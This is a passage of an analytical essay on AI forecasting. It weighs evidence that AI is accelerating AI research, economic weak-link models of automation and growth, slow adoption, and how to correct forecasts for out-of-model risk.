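The breakthrough argument assumes that discoveries will arrive no faster than comparable ones did in the past. The strongest evidence against this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal records. They saw scores for unreleased models, data on training computation and efficiency, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI).

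The main measurement was how fast AECI scores rose. Since October 2025 they had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

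The assessment's summary gives reasons the estimate could be too high or too low. METR may have overestimated the speed-up because AECI favours checkable tasks, because something other than AI improved Anthropic's research, or because Anthropic's progress in the baseline years was unusually slow. If the normal rate was a quarter higher than the one METR measured in those years, the estimated speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.5. METR may also have underestimated the speed-up, because some growth rates had risen again very recently and AECI has at times understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

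Another weakness is that the acceleration is much clearer in models that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could support a single jump at Mythos with no other change in the trend. The unreleased models rule that out, but Anthropic's redactions make METR's evidence hard to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish, who defended the redactions, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research.

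METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a great deal of uncertainty, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the true share is below half. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

$$(\text{research labour})^{0.55}\times(\text{research computation})^{0.45}.$$

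Research computation here means the computation researchers use for experiments, not for a final training run. Doubling the rate of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if only labour grows, but only twice as much of each input if both grow together. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more computation for their experiments, and that leaving this out of an estimate means crediting AI with progress that came from the extra chips.

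The exponents are assumptions, but the objection seems right. It makes little difference to a forecaster who only wants to know whether the old discovery rate still applies, because the pace has roughly doubled either way. It matters more for predicting the next few years, because if extra chips caused half of the speed-up, another doubling will need many more chips.

Companies have also measured how much of the research AI now does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes an index for this. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains the scale, which runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where AI works fully autonomously. At level 4 AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while people oversee it. Claude had reached level 4 for 26%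 of the measured work by August 2026, up from under 1% in February, but it had not reached level 5 in any area. The ratings come from Anthropic's own models, so AI is judging AI's work, and Anthropic may be rating itself generously.

The increase is remarkable, but AI doing 26% of the work would not by itself double the overall speed. If AI did that 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the original time, a speed-up of 1.35 times. To double the overall speed, people and AI would also have to do the remaining 74% about one and a half times as fast. That is plausible, since AI played at least a collaborative role in more than 90% of the work.

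OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and presumably choose harder ones as the agents improve, so the doubling may understate progress. They probably also keep back tasks they expect an agent to fail, which would make 46% too high an estimate for research work in general. A partly reliable assistant also saves less time than its success rate suggests. If a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person has to redo 54% of the tasks from scratch, the average time per task is $0.5+0.54\times3$, or about 2.1 hours, which is a speed-up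 of 1.4.

Individual workers report much larger gains. In Slack polls at Anthropic, users of its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR gave these answers very little weight, because people gave them with little thought and speeding up one worker doesn't speed up the whole company equally. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted from its own studies that calibrated answers are hard to get. A METR survey from the same month found smaller gains of three times the speed and 1.4 to 2 times the value, and METR (2026) gave reasons to doubt even those.

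Measures of output are less subjective than opinions, but they are hard to convert into research progress. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this figure that if the code was as good and as concise as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents at least doubled researchers' effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption that the code stayed as concise is a large one.

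### Why the speed-up may not last

Someone who thinks that discoveries will not speed up can accept all these measurements and still argue that the gains will fade. METR expected diminishing returns, so it thought beforehand that a large acceleration would be surprising. Researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first. If each discovery takes 30% more research than the one before, a single doubling of research speed is offset by the fourth discovery, which takes $1.3^3/2$, or about 1.1, times as long as the first would have taken at the old speed.

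Computation is another possible limit, and commenters debated it at length under Newman's essay. One argued that AI companies already use all their chips day and night, so ten times as many engineers could not run ten times as many experiments. Many tricks that work in a small model also fail in a large one, so the most valuable experiments are expensive and few. He thought AI short of AGI might at most double the speed of research. Another commenter replied that good engineers also make experiments cheaper and easier to run, and that the AI workers would cost little. At early 2025 prices, 50 copies of a Claude model working a quarter of the time would have cost about $400,000 a year, roughly what a company pays one researcher.

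METR's twofold estimate is consistent with the first commenter's ceiling but doesn't show that one exists. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computation that would stop further progress within 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, and said its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. The evidence is too recent to distinguish a one-off doubling from the start of a steeper curve. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Extrapolating the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months could overstate future progress, because the tasks AI took over first were presumably the easiest to take over.

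The most serious doubt is whether AI has sped up the choice of research directions as well as the experiments. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remain in its judgment about which goals to pursue. METR similarly found in interviews that AI assisted researchers much more than it made contributions of its own. A breakthrough depends on both a good direction and the experiments to pursue it. For example, somebody has to think of training a model on its own successful reasoning, and then somebody has to run the many experiments that make it work. If AI makes the experiments ten times faster but people still choose the direction, a company will find out sooner which ideas fail, but may not have better ideas.

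Faster experiments can still produce discoveries. Newman's fast scenario includes a period in which AI can't set a research agenda but runs so many experiments that people stumble on important results. Much of machine learning seems to have advanced through this kind of trial and error. But METR measured scores on checkable tasks, and those scores can start improving twice as fast without breakthroughs, as defined here, becoming more frequent. There is therefore strong evidence that AI development has sped up at one leading company, but much weaker evidence that the kind of discoveries the breakthrough argument requires have sped up by the same factor.

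### Twice the discoveries at twice the pace

How much would a doubled pace help, if it did apply to the missing discoveries? Suppose again that each one takes five years on average and can't begin until the one before is complete. Using the same Poisson calculation as before, the chances of finishing the whole chain are:

| Discoveries and pace | Average total | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 30 years |
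|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 at the old pace | 20 years | 14% | 57% | 85% |
| 4 at twice the pace | 10 years | 57% | 96% | 99.8% |
| 8 at the old pace | 40 years | 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| 8 at twice the pace | 20 years | 5% | 55% | 91% |

If the number of discoveries needed doubles and the pace of research also doubles, the average date of arrival stays the same. A forecaster who learns that AGI needs eight discoveries instead of four, but that research has become twice as fast, should keep her average of 20 years. A chain of eight is less likely than a chain of four to finish unusually early or unusually late, though, so her chance of AGI within ten years should fall from 14% to 5%.

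If the pace of research keeps rising, the number of discoveries needed matters less and less. Eight discoveries that would take 40 years at the old pace would take 20 at twice that pace. If the pace started at double the old one and then doubled every two years, they would take about six years. Four discoveries would take about four years, so halving the list would save only about two. This is one reason people who expect AI to automate research often don't think a long list of missing abilities weakens their forecasts much.

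That result depends on AI speeding up every discovery. Suppose instead that four discoveries remain, each taking five years on average, and that AI triples the pace of three but does not speed up the fourth, perhaps because it requires choosing a research direction that wouldn't improve scores on any existing test. The average total falls from 20 years to 10, the same as if AI had doubled the pace of all four. Even if AI made the first three instantaneous, the fourth would still take five years on average.

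## Whether large economic effects wait for the last missing piece

A single slow discovery can delay AGI for years, but it delays transformative AI only if large economic effects also have to wait for that discovery. This is the last premise of the breakthrough argument. People who accept it usually argue that an economy needs many kinds of work at once, and that doing some of them extremely well doesn't make up for doing the others slowly.

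### What a slow task holds back

Take an insurer that spends 100 hours of work on each claim, 90 on paperwork and 10 on inspecting the damaged building. (These figures are invented.) If AI does the paperwork $s$ times as fast as people did, the whole claim goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.1+0.9/s}.$$

AI that is ten times as fast speeds up the claim by a factor of 5.3, and AI that is a hundred times as fast speeds it up by a factor of 9.2. Even faster AI can't speed it up more than tenfold, because the ten hours of inspection remain.

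How many more claims the insurer settles depends on how many clerks retrain as inspectors. If they all do, the same staff can settle ten times as many claims as before. If none do, the inspectors are as busy as before and the insurer settles no more claims, although it saves the clerks' wages.

Economists call such tasks complements. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how well more of one task makes up for a shortage of another. For the insurer, $\sigma$ is zero. Whenever $\sigma$ is below one, total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is unlimited. Jones and Tonetti (2026) call the scarce tasks "weak links" in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

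Suppose that AI makes most of the economy's tasks free and unlimited, and that the rest account for a share $f$ of costs. Jones and Tonetti first consider what happens if output of the remaining tasks stays the same. Total output then rises by a factor of $(1/f)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, instead let all the workers and equipment that automation frees move to the remaining tasks. The exponent becomes $1/(1-\sigma)$, so the gain is larger by a further factor of $1/f$. With 90% of tasks automated, the two formulas give:

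| Elasticity of substitution | Output gain if freed resources don't move | Gain if they all move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the insurer) | none | 10-fold |
| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |

The two papers disagree largely because they use different cells of this table. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 and the first formula. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than 1%. Automating all cognitive work, which they roughly estimate at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by just under a fifth. Erdil and Besiroglu use 0.5 and the second formula, and get a hundredfold gain from automating 90%. Jones and Tonetti's gain from automating cognitive work would be 78% if the resources it freed raised the inputs to everything else by half.

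Neither choice is obviously right. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for how easily machines replace workers. But these estimates partly reflect automation itself, so they probably overstate how well one task can substitute for another. How easily workers can move between jobs depends on how much time they have. An accountant can't start rewiring buildings next week but might after two years of training.

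### The case for hard limits

In 2023 Arjun Ramani, a journalist at The Economist, and Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, made a broad argument from this logic in *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, published in The Gradient. They point out that steam, electricity and computers all changed the world, yet trend growth per person in the leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year. Machines made televisions and food cheap, and people then spent a growing share of their income on health care and education, which machines had barely improved. Research has weak links too. If AI summarises the literature but people still have to pipette fluids into test tubes, the pipetting limits how soon they can finish the next paper.

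Ramani and Wang next list technical hurdles. Robots lag far behind language models in fine motor control. Much human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people haven't written it down and may be unable to, so AI might have to learn it slowly on the job. The two also doubt that developers can afford another tenfold increase in computing power, and warn that good training text might run out by 2026. These last two concerns have held up less well than the points about robots and tacit knowledge, since OpenAI's o1 improved a great deal on GPT-4o without better pretraining.

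Their third group of hurdles is social. London Underground drivers earn nearly twice the national median, although the technology to replace some or all of their work has existed for decades. Housing, energy, transport and health care make up over a third of American GDP, and regulation and complicated physical work slow change in all of them. AI can also create work. A resident who opposes a new building can use it to produce a thousand-word objection in five minutes, which an official then has to answer. People may also want a human to do some things, as the popularity of human chess suggests.

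Ramani and Wang argue that these hurdles are harder to overcome in combination, since the remaining ones may still hold back the economy after most have been cleared. That is right for sustained, ever-faster growth, which is the main prospect they dispute. It doesn't show that the gains before that point would be small, because they never estimate how much of the economy the remaining hurdles would keep AI from changing. They also say that AI might end up like the steam engine. "Transformative" here means having an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution, so their conclusion is compatible with transformative AI.

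### How much depends on the last few tasks

Some historical evidence supports the weak-link theory. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, yet growth did not accelerate. To get these shares, they had ChatGPT list each sector's essential tasks and judge how far firms had automated each one, which they call a "heroic measurement". They calculate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at their respective tasks, but that minimum falls to 0.1 if automation went half as fast as the shares imply.

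Their model also gives a way to judge the premise. When capital's share of income is steady, growth in income per person is roughly

$$h+\frac{x}{1-\sigma},$$

where $h$ is the rate at which people improve at their own tasks and $x$ is the rate at which automation shrinks the share of tasks that people do. Jones and Tonetti put $h$ at 0.5% and the historical $x$ at 1.7%, which gives about 2.9% a year with $\sigma$ at 0.3. For growth of 30%, $x$ would have to be about 21%. People's share of tasks would then halve every three years or so, instead of every 41.

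In this formula, cutting people's share of tasks from 20% to 10% raises income by the same proportion as cutting it from 2% to 1%. If automation took the share from 19% to 5% and then stopped because a discovery was missing, income per person would still rise 6.7-fold. Spread over 30 years, that is about 6.5% a year, more than double the ceiling that Ramani and Wang describe. Growth would then fall back to the rate at which people improve. A missing discovery that kept the last 5% of tasks from being automated would therefore end the acceleration without preventing transformative AI, but one that blocked automation of most of the preceding 14% could prevent it.

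Jones and Tonetti assume slower automation in their own simulations, so the economic effects arrive much more slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern, incomes in 2060 are 13% above their old trend. In this version, it makes almost no difference for the next 75 years whether people have to do 3% of tasks forever or machines eventually do them all. In a second version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer sector. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This version starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, well above the actual rate.

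Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth can't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links largely explain why economists expect so much less than AI researchers do. The speed of automation seems to matter just as much. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to consider.

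### The case that growth won't wait

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by at least 30%. They think widespread automation followed by such growth is about as likely as not before 2100, and offer three arguments for it.

One is a feedback loop. More workers have more ideas, which raise output, which in the past supported more workers. The loop weakened when higher incomes stopped leading families to have more children, but companies can build more AI workers whenever it is profitable. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that, even with ideas getting harder to find, the loop still accelerates if doubling all machines and AI workers raises output by at least 60%. Most economists would expect that doubling to nearly double output, unless something fixed, such as land, limits it.

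Another argument for rapid growth doesn't depend on new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the hardware and electricity to do one person's work would cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invests 20% of its output, as many Western countries have done, could add AI workers fast enough to grow by 30% a year. The estimate assumes that a brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second. If the true figure is ten times higher, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices, though hardware has been getting cheaper. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure for the brain was at least 100,000 times Erdil and Besiroglu's.

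Both arguments assume AI that can replace people at nearly all work, so they support large effects after the last missing piece arrives, but not before. Only the third argument, the hundredfold gain from automating 90% of tasks, concerns AI that still can't do some tasks, and Erdil and Besiroglu trust it less than the other two. They had no good evidence that the share of tasks left unautomated would be as low as 10%. They also calculated that all the world's computers in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers, which is far short of unlimited output.

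They also make an argument that supports the opposing view. If the share of tasks left to people falls by one percentage point a year, it takes a decade to fall from 20% to 10% but only a year to fall from 2% to 1%. Each halving raises output by the same proportion, so growth is modest for a long time and then extremely fast. A forecaster who expects automation to proceed like this should expect the fastest growth near the end, even though much of the total gain comes earlier.

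Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, puts similar ideas into a simulation that anyone can run. Investment buys computing power and research, which together determine what share of tasks AI can do. The number of "digital workers" on each automated task is the computation assigned to it divided by the computation needed to match one person. Their output raises income, part of which pays for more chips. Tasks are complements. Building factories or data centres too quickly adds to the cost.

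By default, the model lets people move instantly to whatever work remains, an assumption Epoch AI describes as relatively aggressive. Users can choose the opposite extreme, in which people never find another task once AI takes over theirs. The model also assumes a planner who invests for the good of everyone and, by default, foresees what AI will be able to do. Other simplifications, such as leaving out technical progress outside AI, make growth in the model slower than it might otherwise be.

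*GATE* can't show whether a missing discovery would delay large economic effects, because it doesn't model such discoveries. It assumes that enough computation will automate any task the user has marked as automatable, whether that task is writing code or caring for a patient. It is useful for estimating the economic effects once AI has the necessary abilities, given an assumption about how easily workers can move.

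A bottleneck can also disappear without anyone automating the task behind it. The insurer could ask customers to film the damage and send an inspector only to the doubtful cases. Similarly, Jones and Tonetti point out that people tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Nobody had to build a machine that digs the way a labourer does. Firms will find such workarounds for some weak links and not for others, and it is hard to predict which from a list of what AI can't do.

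AI could also work on the remaining bottlenecks directly, for example by designing better robots. Ramani and Wang call this "a narrow path to tread", because research has the same weak links as the rest of the economy. Their argument applies more strongly to laboratory science than to robot software, which engineers can test in simulation thousands of times a day, although the last stages of developing that software still require real robots in real buildings.

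### Robots

Physical work is the largest block of tasks that might stay with people, so progress in robotics matters more for transformative AI than for AGI. In 2023, Ramani and Wang doubted that breakthroughs in robotics would easily follow those in language, pointing out that robots still had trouble with tasks as easy as tying shoelaces. Since then, a general-purpose model, Fable 5.2, has controlled a simulated robot much better than its predecessor did, so some ability seems to carry over to robotics. But a simulation can leave out the worn joints and slippery floors that a real robot has to cope with.

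A robot also has to be reliable. Suppose a factory robot handles 500 parts in a shift and gets 96% of them right (both figures are invented). Someone would have to step in 20 times. Such a robot may already be worth paying for where labour is scarce, but it would still need a worker.

Getting from 96% to 99.99% may take only more data and better hands, or it may take a new idea. Self-driving cars are a warning. Ramani and Wang report that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected 31 predictions about them made by industry insiders since 1960, and that all 27 that had come due by 2023 were wrong. Still, a factory is much easier for a robot than a road is, because the owner can rearrange it to suit the robot.

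### The speed of adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow effects for a different reason. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that impacts will be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", because a technology has to pass through four stages. Narayanan illustrates these in a set of slides for the World Bank, also called *AI as Normal Technology*: first a language model, then a product such as a code editor, then individuals who build simple apps with it, and finally an economy reorganised around software made for each user. Each stage has its own limit on speed. American air traffic control, for example, still uses technology from the middle of the last century, even though the drawbacks are obvious.

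They also object to the RAND team's use of ChatGPT's first 100 million users as an example of rapid change, because people can have access to a tool without changing how they work. A year later the number of users had only doubled, and almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on a given day.

Surveys from 2026 are mostly consistent with this. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses US Census Bureau data, 18% of American firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. More than half of these firms used it in three functions or fewer. Individuals have adopted AI faster. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of people were using generative AI in May 2026, but only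 a quarter of those users, or about 15% of everyone surveyed, reported using it every day.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds measurable productivity gains in narrow tasks, but only early and mixed evidence of gains across the whole economy. It also finds signs of harm to the youngest workers in occupations exposed to AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson's summary of the American economy, in which growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

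Ramani and Wang noticed the same pattern in 2023. Employment in investment services had grown even though computers did many of the tasks, and job postings for radiologists reached a record in 2021 despite predictions that AI would replace them.

This evidence counts against the expectation that AI would transform the economy by the end of 2026. It is weaker evidence that large economic effects require a missing discovery, because slow adoption would produce the same figures even if nothing were missing, and many of the most impressive abilities were only months old. Past technologies don't settle how long the delay will last. The economist Paul Krugman accepts electrification as a good example of delayed economic gains, but gives equal weight to the productivity boom from information technology, which ended disappointingly early, and to the great boom after the Second World War, which wasn't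 driven by any radical new technology.

### Discoveries, time, money and permission

All these obstacles can delay transformative AI, but only some of them support the breakthrough argument. A law that requires a human signature on an audit, for example, will delay a perfect AI system as long as a flawed one. The legislature could repeal that law at any time, without any new discovery in AI.

| Obstacle | What would remove it | Does it support the breakthrough argument? |
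|---|---|---|
| Poor judgment where nothing can check the answer | Possibly a discovery | Yes, if training can't fix it |
| Little learning from months on the job | Possibly a discovery | Yes, if notes and retraining fall short |
| Unreliable robot hands | Better engineering or a discovery, then factories | Partly |
| Too few chips, power stations or robots | Money and construction time | No |
| Firms organised around human staff | Time and management effort | No |
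| Licences, liability and union agreements | Permission | No |
| Customers who prefer a person | A change in taste, if anything | No |

Most of the hurdles in Ramani and Wang's third group belong in the lower rows, as does nearly everything Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Someone convinced by their work has good reason to expect transformative AI to arrive later than AGI, but does not yet have a reason to think AI needs another breakthrough.

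The two kinds of delay can overlap, because firms can start on the slow changes before the discovery arrives. Suppose a missing ability takes until 2036 to discover and the economy needs 15 years to adapt to AI. If nobody can begin adapting until the discovery, the large effects come in 2051. But perhaps 12 of those years go to changes that present AI already justifies, such as putting records in order, rewriting contracts and changing licensing rules, and only the last three require the new ability. Firms that began in 2026 would finish the first part in 2038 and the rest in 2041. They would also have finished in 2041 without any missing ability, so in this example the ten-year wait for the discovery does not delay transformative AI. A discovery in 2045 would delay it by seven years, to 2048.

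## What out-of-model risk is, and which way it points

Out-of-model risk is the chance that a forecast is wrong because of something its model does not represent. Licences, clumsy robots and slow-moving firms are known obstacles, so a forecaster can include them in a model and estimate how long each will take to overcome. The obstacle argument is about whatever the model still leaves out. Out-of-model risk is easy to confuse with other kinds of uncertainty, and allowing for it doesn't always make a forecast later.

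### What the term covers

A simple model that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026 illustrates the difference. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals until the Automated Coder arrives. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes $\log_2 19 \approx 4.2$ doublings, or about 21 months.

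But Kokotajlo thought the current uplift might be as low as 1.04, in which case the same calculation gives about 44 months. The model represents this uncertainty about an input, and running the calculation with many different values gives a spread of dates.

Forecasters can also be unsure which of several known models to use. The project's full model can estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive from coding uplift, from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, or from AI companies' revenue. Each forecaster weights the three methods and combines the results. Epoch AI weighted older forecasts in a similar way, and warned that the weights did not necessarily reflect its staff's all-things-considered views.

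The three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. But the agreement is limited evidence, because the methods differ only in how they set the capability level at which the Automated Coder arrives. They share the rest of the model, including its projections of computing power, so a mistake there would move all three dates together.

A condition that a forecast states openly is different again, because readers know they have to account for it separately. The project's forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If a government halted AI development next year, the forecasts would not be wrong, because they never covered that case. Anyone who wants to predict the actual date also has to estimate the chance of a halt.

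Out-of-model risk is what remains after all this. It includes factors the forecaster knows about but hasn't modelled, such as a shortage of good training data, as well as factors nobody has thought of and plain mistakes. Until August, for example, the project's model treated the present rate of progress as if AI contributed nothing to it. As AI's contribution grew, this approximation would have made its forecast date for the Automated Coder too early.

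One model can include a factor that another leaves out. A straight extrapolation of METR's measurements leaves out a slowdown in chip production, but the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes one, along with the speed-up from AI doing AI research. Critics who say that this model ignores either factor are mistaken.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, gave the standard treatment of this problem. Let $s$ be the chance that the argument behind a calculation is sound, $m$ the probability of the event if it is sound, and $f$ the probability of the event if it isn't. The overall probability is then

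$$p=s\,m+(1-s)\,f.$$

A published calculation supplies only $m$. Readers have to estimate $s$ and $f$ for themselves.

Suppose a report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Her estimate should be just over one in a million, about a thousand times higher than the report's, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

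Ord and colleagues divided an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, because they thought the usual division into model uncertainty and parameter uncertainty missed too many kinds of error. They gave historical examples of errors in each. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

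A sound argument, in their sense, can leave things out as long as it is adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question. Newton's mechanics, for example, is adequate for designing bridges even though it is wrong about electrons. So the first premise of the obstacle argument, that every model omits something, doesn't by itself show that any model deserves little trust. The omissions have to be large enough to change the forecast date.

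Their main case was the Large Hadron Collider, which some people feared might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano had found no significant risk. They published no probability, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano put the chance below $10^{-40}$ at a conference.

Ord and colleagues asked how often arguments of this quality turn out to be flawed, without claiming to have found an error in the physics. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals get. An earlier safety analysis, for a collider at Brookhaven in New York, put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year, but its argument had about 30 steps.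 If each step had even a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error in the argument would be about 0.3%.

That earlier analysis did contain a flaw, which nobody noticed until the collider had been running for five years. It relied on the fact that natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth or the visible stars, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original, so finding a mistake in a reassuring argument doesn't always make the danger look greater.

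For the Large Hadron Collider, they imagined a society willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster would have to be below $1.5\times10^{-7}$. If one in 10,000 such safety arguments is flawed, the chance of disaster when the argument is flawed must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without further argument.

This last step is the weakest, because a flawed proof that something is safe doesn't make it dangerous, and 0.15% might be far too high. But they were right that the physicists' calculation can't supply this number. A second, independent argument can help, since both would have to fail. Giddings and Mangano had offered three arguments for safety: that black holes would evaporate, that they would lose their charge only if current physics was wrong, and that any dangerous ones would already have destroyed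 white dwarfs and neutron stars.

### The correction applied to AI

People trust AI forecasting models much less than they trust particle physics, so the correction can matter even when the model's probability isn't tiny. Suppose that a model gives a 70% chance of AGI by some date. A forecaster has 80% trust in it, and thinks that if it is unsound, the chance is 20%. Her forecast is

$$0.8\times70\%+0.2\times20\%=60\%.$$

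Now take a model that gives 0.4%, like the ten-step forecast by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. With 90% trust in the model and the same 20% otherwise, the result is

$$0.9\times0.4\%+0.1\times20\%=2.4\%.$$

The correction has lowered a confident early forecast and raised a confident late one sixfold. Rearranging the formula shows why:

$$p-m=(1-s)(f-m).$$

Distrusting the model pulls the forecast towards the fallback figure, which is the probability the forecaster would give without the model. This raises the forecast if the fallback figure is higher than the model's and lowers it if it is lower. In the second example, the fallback figure accounts for about 85% of the result. If the model had given 0.04% instead of 0.4%, the corrected forecast would still be about 2%. Most of the detailed work behind a very low probability is therefore wasted unless the forecaster trusts the method almost completely.

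The fallback figure has to come from another source, such as surveys of researchers or a different kind of model. It should also allow for what the original model's failure would reveal. If a trend model proved unsound, the most likely explanation might be that the trend had broken, and a forecaster would need to ask whether it is more likely to break upwards or downwards.

### Why omissions might mostly cause delay

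Experience suggests that surprises delay projects. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they know that similar work ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took about 56. Even when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted an average of only 49 days. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had thought most likely.

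Few students writing a thesis plan for the flu, a supervisor's holiday or a chapter that needs rewriting. Each is unlikely, but something of the kind usually happens. AI development also involves many people and steps, so a forecasting model with smooth progress between milestones could leave out similar delays.

There is also a logical reason to expect delay. A milestone that requires several conditions arrives only when the last of them is met, as a commenter on *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, a discussion of Cotra's model, pointed out. Leaving out a necessary condition can therefore make a forecast too early but never too late. For example, if four independent conditions each have an 80% chance of being met by 2032, a model that includes only two of them gives the milestone a 64% chance ($0.8^2$) of arriving by then, while a model that includes all four gives it 41%.

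This argument is stronger for some milestones than for others. A single company can reach the Automated Coder milestone, so a model of that company's computing power and research may cover most of what the milestone requires. Transformative AI also depends on hospitals, factories and legislatures. The further a milestone is from what a model measures, the more of its requirements the model probably omits.

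### Why they might not

Models leave out alternative routes as well as requirements, and omitting a route can only make a forecast too late. If there is a 41% chance that all four conditions above are met, an overlooked, independent route with a 20% chance of success raises the total to 53%. Omitting feedback has the same effect. For example, the AI Futures Project's model leaves out AI designing better chips or building more factories, which could speed up the later stages. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that Lifland moved one model's date for the Automated Coder about 1.5 years later and its date for AI that matches top experts 1.5 years earlier.

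The evidence on planning also applies less well to AI forecasts than it first seems. Buehler and his colleagues found that people underestimated their own completion times but not other people's, and most AI forecasters aren't building the systems whose arrival they predict. Todd's comparison of forecasts with 18 months of progress fits this pattern. The leaders of AI companies, predicting their own work, were slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Superforecasters, predicting someone else's work, underestimated progress by more than any other group except perhaps the general public.

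Kahneman and Tversky's remedy for the planning fallacy was to ignore the plan and look at how long comparable projects had taken. Extrapolating a trend does something similar, because past AI progress already includes the effects of failed training runs, chip shortages and ideas that came to nothing. A forecaster who extends the trend and then lowers the forecast to allow for the same kinds of obstacles counts them twice.

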